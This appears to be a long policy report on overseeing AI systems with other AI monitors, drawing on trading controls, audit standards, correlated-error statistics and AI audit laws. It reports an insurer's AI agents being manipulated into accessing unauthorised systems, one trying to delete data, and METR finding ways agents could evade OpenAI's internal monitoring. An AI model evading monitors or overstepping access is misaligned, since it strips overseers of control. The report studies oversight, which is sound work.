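When a faulty trading program repeats an order many times a second, a person can't react fast enough to prevent the damage, so software blocks the orders and people deal with what follows. Suppose a program sends the same order, for 500 shares at €50, 1,000 times a second. Each order has a normal price and is worth only €25,000, so limits on price and value would let it through. If every order were executed, a throttle set at 200 executions would stop the program after a fifth of a second, when it had spent €5 million. Without a throttle or a limit on messages, the program would have sent orders worth €125 million by the time an alert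 appeared after five seconds, and would send another 30,000 orders if the trader took 30 seconds to react.

The regulation makes it much easier to stop trading than to resume it. Software can block an order by itself, but the firm can send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers verify the exception and a designated person authorises it for that trade alone. This suits trading because a wrongly blocked order usually costs the firm no more than a missed trade. Claude Code's auto mode is similar in that it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

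The trader in charge of the program and a risk-control team both watch the alerts. The team does not answer to the trader and can challenge them. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach both at all times. Compliance staff need only a general understanding of the trading programs, but they must stay in touch with colleagues who know the details and with whoever can use the kill function. The firm must also know which program, and which trader, trading desk or client, is behind every order. It needs this information to stop one faulty program without stopping the others.

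Surveillance for manipulation comes closest to what an AI overseer does, because it involves interpretation. A large order that a trader cancels a moment later could be an attempt to mislead others or an honest change of plan. The regulation allows for false alarms and missed cases, and requires firms to review at least once a year how well the surveillance system limits both. It also requires the software to do less when interpreting behaviour than when measuring an order. A pre-trade control must block an order that is too large, but the surveillance system only has to raise an alert, which staff check against the firm's other trading before the compliance team decides what to do.

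Every year, the firm must also assess all its trading systems and controls and test whether they would withstand twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. The risk managers write a report, internal auditors examine it if the firm has any, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any faults it describes. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting the rules.

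### A chief executive's signature

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them. According to a summary on JD Supra, brokers must apply their risk controls automatically and before each trade. Having people check the orders afterwards, even carefully, would not satisfy the rule. Europe's rules on human review, by contrast, require a person for most of the decisions they cover, even when a machine would be accurate.

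The American rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify the controls each year. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers, asks firms whether they test how effective and reasonable their controls are, and how they use the results for the certification. It also asks whether they have checked that vendors' tools meet the rule, and how they keep "direct and exclusive control" of the thresholds. Similarly, EU brokers that give clients direct electronic access may use another company's controls, but only the broker may set the limits.

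A certificate is only as reliable as the review behind it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports in its 2026 findings that some firms let an exchange or trading platform set their financial thresholds, and some never reviewed completed trades for possible manipulation. Others had not documented their annual review, and some had no list of the systems, controls and thresholds they had examined. A chief executive who signs on that basis knows little more than the benefits official with the two-page report. The trading rules are therefore good evidence of what regulators will formally accept, but weaker evidence of what firms do.

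### Accountability in place of a human in the loop

Financial regulators now face AI agents whose actions are harder to check than the size of an order. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), published by Risk.net, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested in May 2026 that overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. Both institutions explained their thinking in more detail in June.

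The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft, treats human approval of every decision as one option among several. Such approval might suit health-insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. Under another option, "AI-in-the-loop", an AI system raises alerts and people respond to them, much as in trading surveillance. For AI agents, the draft accepts that monitoring "may need to be continuous or performed by AI", but institutions and individuals would still be ultimately accountable.

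The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* emphasizes this passage. The draft permits AI overseers but also calls for human oversight. Staff who did not design a system should monitor it, and a person might have to approve any payment above a certain value. Banks should also investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations, since they may be rubber-stamping. None of this is binding. The final version, which the FSB published in October after a public consultation, still lists human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy among 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

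Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described this as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden did not propose AI overseers as the replacement. One possibility she raised was a kill switch for an entire market, in case faulty AI models caused a crash. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for a kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

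A market-wide switch addresses a danger that controls within each firm can miss. If many firms' agents react to the same news in the same way, they can together drive prices down even while each stays within its own limits. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined this risk again in November. AI overseers could make the risk worse if most banks rented them from the same few developers, because the overseers might all miss the same fault or halt trading at the same moment.

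Banks and insurers have been moving in the same direction as the regulators. At three roundtables in late 2025, summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several firms said they could no longer validate complex AI by working out how its inputs produce its outputs. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems do. These firms would have to pay for human reviewers, so they have an interest in needing fewer. But the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an expert group that includes academics also thought a human in the loop would come under strain as agents moved from back offices into markets. The industry has not given up on keeping a human in the loop. Bowie (2026), in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, reported in October that speakers at a Bloomberg event still stressed its importance, and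 asked how long that would last.

Accountability can replace human review only if the accountable person knows what to do. The head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said that accountability for regulated activities and outcomes "must remain clear", according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) objected that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, and saw a gap in senior managers' accountability. If that is right, an executive could be answerable for an AI monitor without knowing how often to test it or how many missed errors are too many. Without a long list of specific duties like the one executives at trading firms have, accountability is a much less reassuring replacement for human review.

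### Why an AI overseer is harder to trust than a price limit

A firm can find out exactly what a fixed limit does. If the maximum order is €1 million, the firm can send test orders of €999,999 and €1,000,001 and check that the control blocks only the larger one. It can also read the rule to confirm that it would block every order above the limit. An AI overseer that blocks one destructive command may miss the same command worded differently. Testing the overseer shows the firm only how often it succeeds on cases like those tested, however many tests it passes.

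The trading rules offer no model for deciding what success rate is good enough. The question hardly arises for pre-trade controls. For surveillance, where errors are unavoidable, the EU tells firms to minimise both false alarms and misses but lets them decide how to balance the two. If a firm gets the balance wrong, it mostly wastes staff time or fails to notice some manipulation, whereas the same mistake at a benefits agency could leave claimants without money for rent.

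People can also trick an AI overseer. DIGIT reports a case from the FSB's final version in which a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files. An overseer built on a similar model might be open to the same manipulation, which wouldn't work on a fixed control such as a price limit.

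Firms can use both. A company could let an AI classifier judge each of a coding agent's commands and also stop the agent automatically if it deletes more than 100 files in an hour. The fixed limit would still work if the classifier was fooled. But limits like this catch sudden or extreme failures much better than steady ones. The benefits system that divides a summer's wages by twelve has wrongly refused 2,000 claims every month, so a check for a jump in refusals would miss the error. A check for unusual incomes would miss it too, because $2,000 a month is an ordinary income.

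The trading rules also depend on a harmless default, which the benefits case lacks. A trading control can block a doubtful order. If an overseer of benefit decisions holds up a doubtful payment, somebody may go hungry, but if it lets the payment through, it may waste public money. It could send every doubtful case to a person, but the agency would then need enough staff to handle them.

Several conditions from trading still make sense for an AI overseer, with the changes shown here.

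| Condition in the trading rules | What an AI overseer would need |
|---|---|
| A designated person approves each new system and substantial update | The same, but the person must also know which faults the overseer does not look for |
| The firm controls the limits, even in a vendor's tool | Control over the overseer's instructions and threshold, and a say in when the vendor changes the model |
| Staff can stop the system at once | People or a simpler system ready to take over, since stopping may leave claims undecided or a task half finished |
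| Records link every order to a program and to a trader, desk or client | Records of what the overseer examined in each case, including the cases it cleared |
| The firm validates its systems every year | Validation after every change of model as well, using planted errors of many kinds |

Even an overseer that met all these conditions would not give claimants a fair procedure. The EU's trading standard gives nobody a right to reasons or an appeal when a control blocks an order. A firm hardly needs those rights because it sets the limits itself, but a claimant has no say over an overseer's settings. The FSB draft reflects this difference by listing appeals as a form of oversight, for instance for customers who suspect that an AI system refused them a loan because of bias. So the trading rules are a fairly good model for an AI monitor that watches a company's own coding agent, but they are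 incomplete for systems that oversee decisions about people.

### Reducing human review in stages

Regulators could also begin with full human review and reduce it as they learn how well a system performs. Utah is trying this with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions after they are made, and from then on checks only a weekly sample. The system, from Nolla Health, may prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

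The pilot shows a regulator treating human review of an AI system's decisions about patients as something to reduce over time, but it isn't direct evidence about AI overseers. The EU's trading standard has a milder version of the same idea, requiring firms to start a new program with cautious limits and watch it more closely at first.

If 3% of the AI's prescriptions were wrong, there would be only about a 5% chance that the first 100 patients all received correct ones (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a clean record at that point is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. A clean record after 500 patients would be equally good evidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctor recognises every mistake, which is doubtful given the Greek teachers' trouble with harsh AI marks.

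An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes are likely to be minor and the patient can go to a doctor. The same test would be almost useless for a monitor that guards against very rare destructive commands. To reduce human review of such a monitor in stages, a company would have to test it with planted commands and keep inventing new kinds, since its record on familiar kinds would be weak evidence of how well it catches others.

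In the stages that Becker's describes, human review only decreases. The FSB's draft suggests that banks also define triggers for moving between forms of oversight, based on how well a system performs. In Utah, a trigger like this could require the doctor to approve every prescription again if a weekly sample contained two wrong ones. The execution throttle in trading already brings a person back before the annual review, because the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

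## Audit standards applied to an AI auditor

A company that validates its own AI monitor every year may learn a lot about how well the monitor works, but everyone else has to take the company's word for the result. Investors have long had the same problem with company accounts, and they rely on auditors to solve it. To make a check believable to outsiders, auditing standards require the checker to be independent and competent, gather enough evidence, keep records and answer for mistakes.

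These standards were written for human auditors, so applying them to an AI system that audits another takes some interpretation. The term "AI auditor" adds confusion because recent laws use it for a person or firm that audits AI systems, while in AI-on-AI oversight the auditor is itself an AI system.

### What an auditor promises

Many auditors follow an international standard called ISAE 3000 when they examine carbon emissions, computer systems, or other subjects besides past financial accounts. The auditor examines something that one party is responsible for against stated criteria and gives a conclusion for other people to rely on. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the subject meets the criteria in all important respects. For "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest that the subject fails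 to meet the criteria in an important respect.

The criteria must be complete, meaning they leave out nothing likely to affect the users' decisions. The benefits agency's monitor would fail this requirement however accurate it was, because it checks only whether each decision follows from the income on file. A legislator deciding whether to rely on the agency would also want to know whether it counts income in the right month. An auditor who followed ISAE 3000 would have to reject the monitor's criterion and use benefits law instead. An AI auditor might apply benefits law well, but someone has to be responsible for choosing it as the criterion.

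ISAE 3000 also assumes that the practitioner is a person or a firm. The partner in charge needs assurance skills from long training and practice, and takes responsibility for the whole engagement. A new California law similarly defines an auditor of AI as "a person, partnership, or corporation" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An AI system can't hold either role, though a human auditor may use one as a tool.

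Two standards deal specifically with AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems through policies, risk assessments, monitoring and internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know. A certificate would show that the benefits agency has a process for finding faults in its AI systems, but not that the process has found the fault that affects seasonal workers.

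### Competence and evidence

Financial auditors already use software to search millions of transactions, and their regulators have begun to set conditions for its use. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, amended its evidence standards for technology-assisted analysis. The changes apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors must investigate what the unusual items picked out by their software mean, and evaluate whether the electronic information the company supplies is reliable. International standards require evidence that is sufficient in amount and appropriate in quality. One of them warns auditors about automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

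An AI auditor can easily meet the requirement for quantity of evidence. It could check all 50,000 of the benefits agency's monthly decisions, where a person might sample 100. But if it takes the monthly income figure from the agency's file, 50,000 checks are no better than one as evidence of how the agency calculated that figure. A person would get better evidence by phoning three refused claimants and asking when they had earned their money.

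Audit firms may not know whether their AI tools improve their work. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits, with a worked example and advice on what to document. Its accompanying review of the six largest UK firms found that they did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. The firms approved tools that seemed suitable before using them, but this approval does not show that the tools helped auditors catch more problems.

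Research on audits of AI systems suggests that AI help can improve one part of an audit and weaken another. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested prompts that might provoke harmful answers, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The human auditors decided what to test, what counted as a failure and what to submit.

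With AI help, the average share of the auditors' attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the auditors tried a wider range of approaches. However, they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, and its suggestions could narrow what they tried next. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for using AI to search for failures than for using it to judge them.

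Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such audits. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a successful attack after a fix, and they thought the auditing agents needed evaluation too. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but their demands resemble those of ISAE 3000, which requires an assurance practitioner who relies on an outside expert to assess that expert's competence and objectivity.

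A human auditor usually demonstrates competence through qualifications and experience, but an AI auditor has to demonstrate it through tests, which cover only some kinds of error. From 2029, the California law requires firms that carry out the audits it covers to register and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, though they may redact trade secrets. Their reports must also list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess. These requirements would give a firm a reason to disclose that it had not tested its AI auditor on seasonal earnings.

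### Records that another auditor could follow

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor's records must let an experienced practitioner with no connection to the engagement understand what the auditor did, what the evidence showed and how the auditor reached the conclusion. An AI system can log every step, but the log may not explain its conclusion, and a language model's written reasons may not match the process that produced its answer. The practical alternative is to rerun the same check and compare the results.

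For *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI assurance in public services, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Across five runs with identical settings, about 5% of the questions did not get the same label every time. Eight reasonable set-ups of the model were almost equally accurate, matching human coders' labels 68% to 70% of the time, but 24% of the questions did not get the same label from all eight.

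If a benefits agency used an AI auditor this way, two honest audits with the same overall accuracy could clear different claimants. The auditor's records would therefore need to include the exact model version, its instructions and settings, and the results of repeated runs. Such records are easy to lose. In Yorke's own study, someone deleted the cloud environment that held the original responses, leaving usable results for only eight of 17 set-ups. The repeated runs came five months later and used a model name that does not identify a fixed version, so some differences may reflect changes to the model.

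Reporting choices can also make an auditor look better than it is. When Yorke dropped every question on which the eight set-ups disagreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels changed. Yorke also tested a rule that sends outputs with low confidence scores to a person. The same threshold sent 41% of outputs for review under one set-up and 0.9% under another, although in some set-ups the score may not have reflected confidence in the final answer. An agency could truthfully report in both cases that "people review all uncertain cases".

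The 37 UK and EU policy documents that Yorke examined generally call for testing and human oversight, but let providers and public bodies choose many of the measures and thresholds. This discretion makes sense, because a tool that sorts letters does not need to be as accurate as one that audits refusals of benefits. But it means outsiders learn little from a statement that a system passed its tests unless they also know who set the pass mark and which cases the tests left out.

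### When two checkers miss the same errors

Auditors usually understand independence as freedom from the organisation they audit. An AI auditor also needs to avoid correlated error, both with the system it checks and with any other monitor that has already checked the same cases. Suppose one monitor misses a share *p* of errors and a second misses a share *q*, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss a given error is

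P(both miss) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If the two monitors' misses are unrelated, *r* is 0 and only *pq* remains. The rest of the formula is the covariance of their misses, which is how much more often both miss the same error than they would by chance. The table shows how many of 10,000 errors both monitors would miss if the first misses 5%.

| Second monitor's miss rate | Correlation *r* | Probability that both miss | Errors that get through |
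|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 5% | 0.1 | about 0.7% | about 73 |
| 5% | 0.5 | about 2.6% | about 263 |
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 500 |
| 20% | 0 | 1% | 100 |

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor stops nearly half of the 500 errors that the first one misses, and 263 get through. A company that multiplied the two 5% miss rates together would expect only 25 to get through. The company would do better with a second monitor that misses 20% of errors, as long as its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's.

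To calculate *r*, the correlation between two monitors' misses, an audit firm would have to run both monitors on the same planted errors and count the errors both missed. Their separate accuracy figures are not enough, because they don't show how many misses overlap. If each monitor missed 50 of 1,000 errors and 26 of those were the same, *r* would be about 0.5. If their misses were unrelated, they would share only two or three.

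In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are. They started from an existing measure of how often two models are both right or both wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this number is the same as *r*. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer.

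In one study, nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains some of this, since better models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.45 for the three largest judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for the four smallest. One large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

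Earlier studies had found that language models favour their own answers, and some public rankings respond by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Results from Goel and colleagues suggest that this is not enough, because a judge may also favour other models similar to it. The same concern applies when a developer has one of its models grade another during training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when they differed more from the smaller ones.

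This is direct evidence of how well AI systems judge other AI systems, but not of whether people accept them as judges. The models are now old, and the task was marking exam answers rather than spotting dangerous commands. Larger judges showed less favouritism, so the favouritism may have weakened since. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result across more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

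Using several copies of one model is weaker still. All eight of Yorke's set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, and on 191 of those, or 21%, the label differed from the human coders'. If the set-ups had made errors independently and each had been wrong 30% of the time, the expected number of questions with eight wrong labels would have been about 0.08 out of the 1,199 with complete results (0.3⁸ × 1,199). The human coders may have been wrong about some of the 191, and some questions reasonably fit two topics. Even so, an agency that reported unanimous approval by eight AI auditors would give claimants much less reassurance than it seemed to.

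### Laws that require an outside audit

Several laws require audits of AI systems or of the companies that run them. Their independence rules cover money, employment and previous work, but none requires measuring correlated error.

| Law | What the audit covers | Who may do it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring software, each year, for differences by sex, race and ethnicity | A person or group with no part in making or using the tool and no financial interest | A summary of the results |
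| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The largest platforms' compliance with the Act, each year | An expert organisation with no related consulting work for a year before and after, and no more than ten years of audits in a row | The audit report and the platform's response |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers' compliance with rules on safety frameworks, each year from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A high-level summary |
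| California SB 53 | No required audit | Not applicable | The developer's safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No required audit | Not applicable | The developer's safety framework |

New York City's audit would be the easiest for an AI system to carry out, because the main result is a simple ratio. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 in the same companies.

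The EU audit covers more and requires more judgment. A delegated regulation from the European Commission requires auditors to reach reasonable assurance and to consider the risk that their own procedures miss something. The audit covers compliance with the rules on complaints, so an auditor would have to decide whether qualified staff really supervise the AI system that rejected the Belgian knife-maker's appeal. The auditor could use AI to search the rejected complaints for patterns, but would also have to take a position on whether a person must see each complaint, which is disputed.

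Illinois is the only one of the three states with this kind of AI safety law to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). The auditor must have technical expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

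Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Crowell & Moring mentions "model risks and mitigations", and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which suggests a narrower scope. If a developer promises in its framework that an AI monitor will read every session of its internal coding agents, an auditor could check whether the monitor does. But if the developer promises only "appropriate monitoring", it might pass with a monitor that misses half of the dangerous actions.

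In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Besides the register of auditors, the state will develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed may pay these organisations, but the payment may not depend on the result.

Opponents of the register argued that it came too early. According to Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors and that a register without them would create distrust. The same objection applies to Illinois, where auditors will have to follow generally accepted standards that mostly don't yet exist for frontier AI. But auditors have little reason to agree on standards until they have clients, and developers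 will need auditors in Illinois from 2028.

### An outside test of an AI overseer

In 2026, outsiders examined some of the AI systems that developers use to oversee their own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the AI monitor that reads the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents. Rein works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Kaufman for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen employees, to learn how much of the agents' work the monitor covered and whether agents could disable or subvert it.

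METR found several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning training runs when the test began. OpenAI has since said it patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

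Financial auditors would call a check of coverage a test of completeness. An auditor who suspects that a shop is hiding sales starts with the stock that left the warehouse, because the hidden sales aren't in the sales ledger. An AI auditor that reread every session the monitor had received could find the monitor's misjudgments but not the sessions that never reached it. To find those, it would need separate records of everything the agents did. For this kind of test, access to the right records matters more than whether the auditor is human.

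Access to the monitor's instructions matters too. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used human experts and language models to review developers' standing instructions to 88 commercial AI products, and found that about 40% had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. The study did not focus on monitors, but a developer could just as easily instruct a monitor to ignore a whole category of actions, and the monitor's accuracy on the remaining categories would not reveal this.

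The OpenAI exercise was a stress test, not an audit. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a shorter account, so outsiders can't examine all the evidence. METR had run a similar three-week test at Anthropic a few months earlier. METR (2026) also reported new vulnerabilities there, but concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in a risk report Anthropic had published. The Anthropic test was closer to what ISAE 3000 requires, because METR compared the monitoring with a public claim the company had made about it. Both companies cooperated voluntarily, which a company hiding a serious gap might not have done.

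### Who evaluates the evaluators

As developers and legislators have come to depend on outside evaluators, critics have started to examine the evaluators' independence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about the field's independence and its science. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" about a White House agreement with AI companies. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm has a commercial interest in the answer.

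Evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. In September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says developers should not own or govern evaluation organisations, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. It also asks developers to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. This might reduce correlated error among human evaluators.

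*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the forum's members share funders with one another and exchange staff with the industry. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether an evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether the evaluator recently left or has a job offer. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company before its stock market listing, and the answer on the form was still "No". By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous four years.

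These gaps do not show that any evaluation was biased, and Bak-Coleman's examples come from information that the people and organisations involved had published. Strict rules could also exclude many of the people who can test the most advanced systems, since they learned how to do so at the companies that build them. Still, readers of an evaluation can't see how hard the evaluator looked for problems, so they have to judge it partly by the evaluator's incentives.

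California's register will close two of the gaps for the audits it covers. From 2029, a person may not discuss a job with a company while auditing it, and an audit firm may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous year, had a significant role in what is being audited. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule.

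Evaluators still need repeat business under both laws. The Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the new laws, recalled evaluators telling her they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Financial auditors have the same problem, since the companies they audit pay them. Regulators respond by inspecting auditors, limiting the other work they can do and, in some countries, requiring companies to change auditors.

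The people who deploy an AI auditor may want a job at the audited company, own its shares or hope to be invited back, even though the AI has none of these interests. They choose its instructions, its threshold and which results to publish. The audit also depends on the company that made the underlying model. A firm auditing Anthropic would depend on a competitor if it used an OpenAI model, and on Anthropic itself if it used an Anthropic model. Bak-Coleman raises a similar concern about people, noting that Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which became an assessor of OpenAI in November 2026. Whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire is not public.

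An audit firm could reduce its dependence on a model's developer by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, so that the developer could not change it or withdraw access during the audit. The firm would still need to test whether the model shares the blind spots of the system under audit.

### Who pays for a wrong conclusion

Auditors have a reason to be careful because they can lose money, clients or their licence over a bad audit. California's law requires the auditor to sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law, and to keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register, which would end its right to carry out these audits. A person or firm faces these penalties even if an AI system did all the checks.

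An audit may also protect the company that paid for it. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not decisive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could therefore cite a clean report in its defence, and the plaintiff could reply that the AI auditor had never checked for the fault that caused the harm. That reply would be much stronger if the report had to state what the auditor did not check.

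People harmed by a bad audit may have no claim against the auditor. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors did not owe a duty of care to investors who had relied on the accounts to buy its shares. If an audit firm wrongly certified the benefits agency's systems, the agency might recover its fee, but a court that followed similar reasoning might give the hotel worker nothing. The worker would be in the same position whether a person or an AI system had done the checks. To give claimants a remedy, a legislature would have to make the agency or the audit firm directly liable to them.

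## Which assurances raise acceptance of automated oversight

An organisation that uses software to judge people can offer them assurances such as an outside audit, an explanation, an appeal, a human decision or fewer errors. In the most detailed comparison of these assurances so far, the audit raised acceptance the least. That comparison, like nearly all the evidence on assurances, concerns AI systems that make decisions, so applying it to AI overseers requires some inference.

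### What job seekers chose

For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 job seekers in the US, eight times each, which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which of four procedural features they offered. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a respondent chose a system. The last column gives the cut in wrongful rejections that had about the same effect.

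| Feature | Effect, in percentage points | Similar to cutting wrongful rejections by |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 | 20 points |
| AI screens and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 | 18 points |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 | 11 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 | 9 points |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 | 9 points |
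| An independent bias audit | 6.8 | 5 points |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% was worth 28.5 points, about the same as putting a person in charge. The conversions are rough because averages across respondents do not show what any one person would give up.

The small difference between the top two rows is surprising. When an AI system screens applicants first, no person sees the ones it rejects, so no one can correct a wrongful rejection. Respondents still gave this arrangement about 90% of the credit they gave to a human who sees everyone. The difference didn't grow when the system made more mistakes, as it should have if respondents wanted a person to catch wrongful rejections. An organisation that has an AI overseer screen cases for human reviewers might get most of the public credit for human involvement while giving little protection to people whose cases the overseer never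 passes on.

### Why an appeal kept its value

An appeal that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would help 5 of every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 10% of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30%. People who wanted an appeal only to correct errors should therefore have wanted it much more at the higher error rate.

The value of an appeal changed by only 0.1 points between the lowest and highest error rates. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points in either direction as negligible, and the 90% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to +2.2. The values of the human option, the explanation and the audit also stayed within that limit. A human decision was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest. That drop also counts against the error-correction theory, but it was not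 significant in an alternative statistical model.

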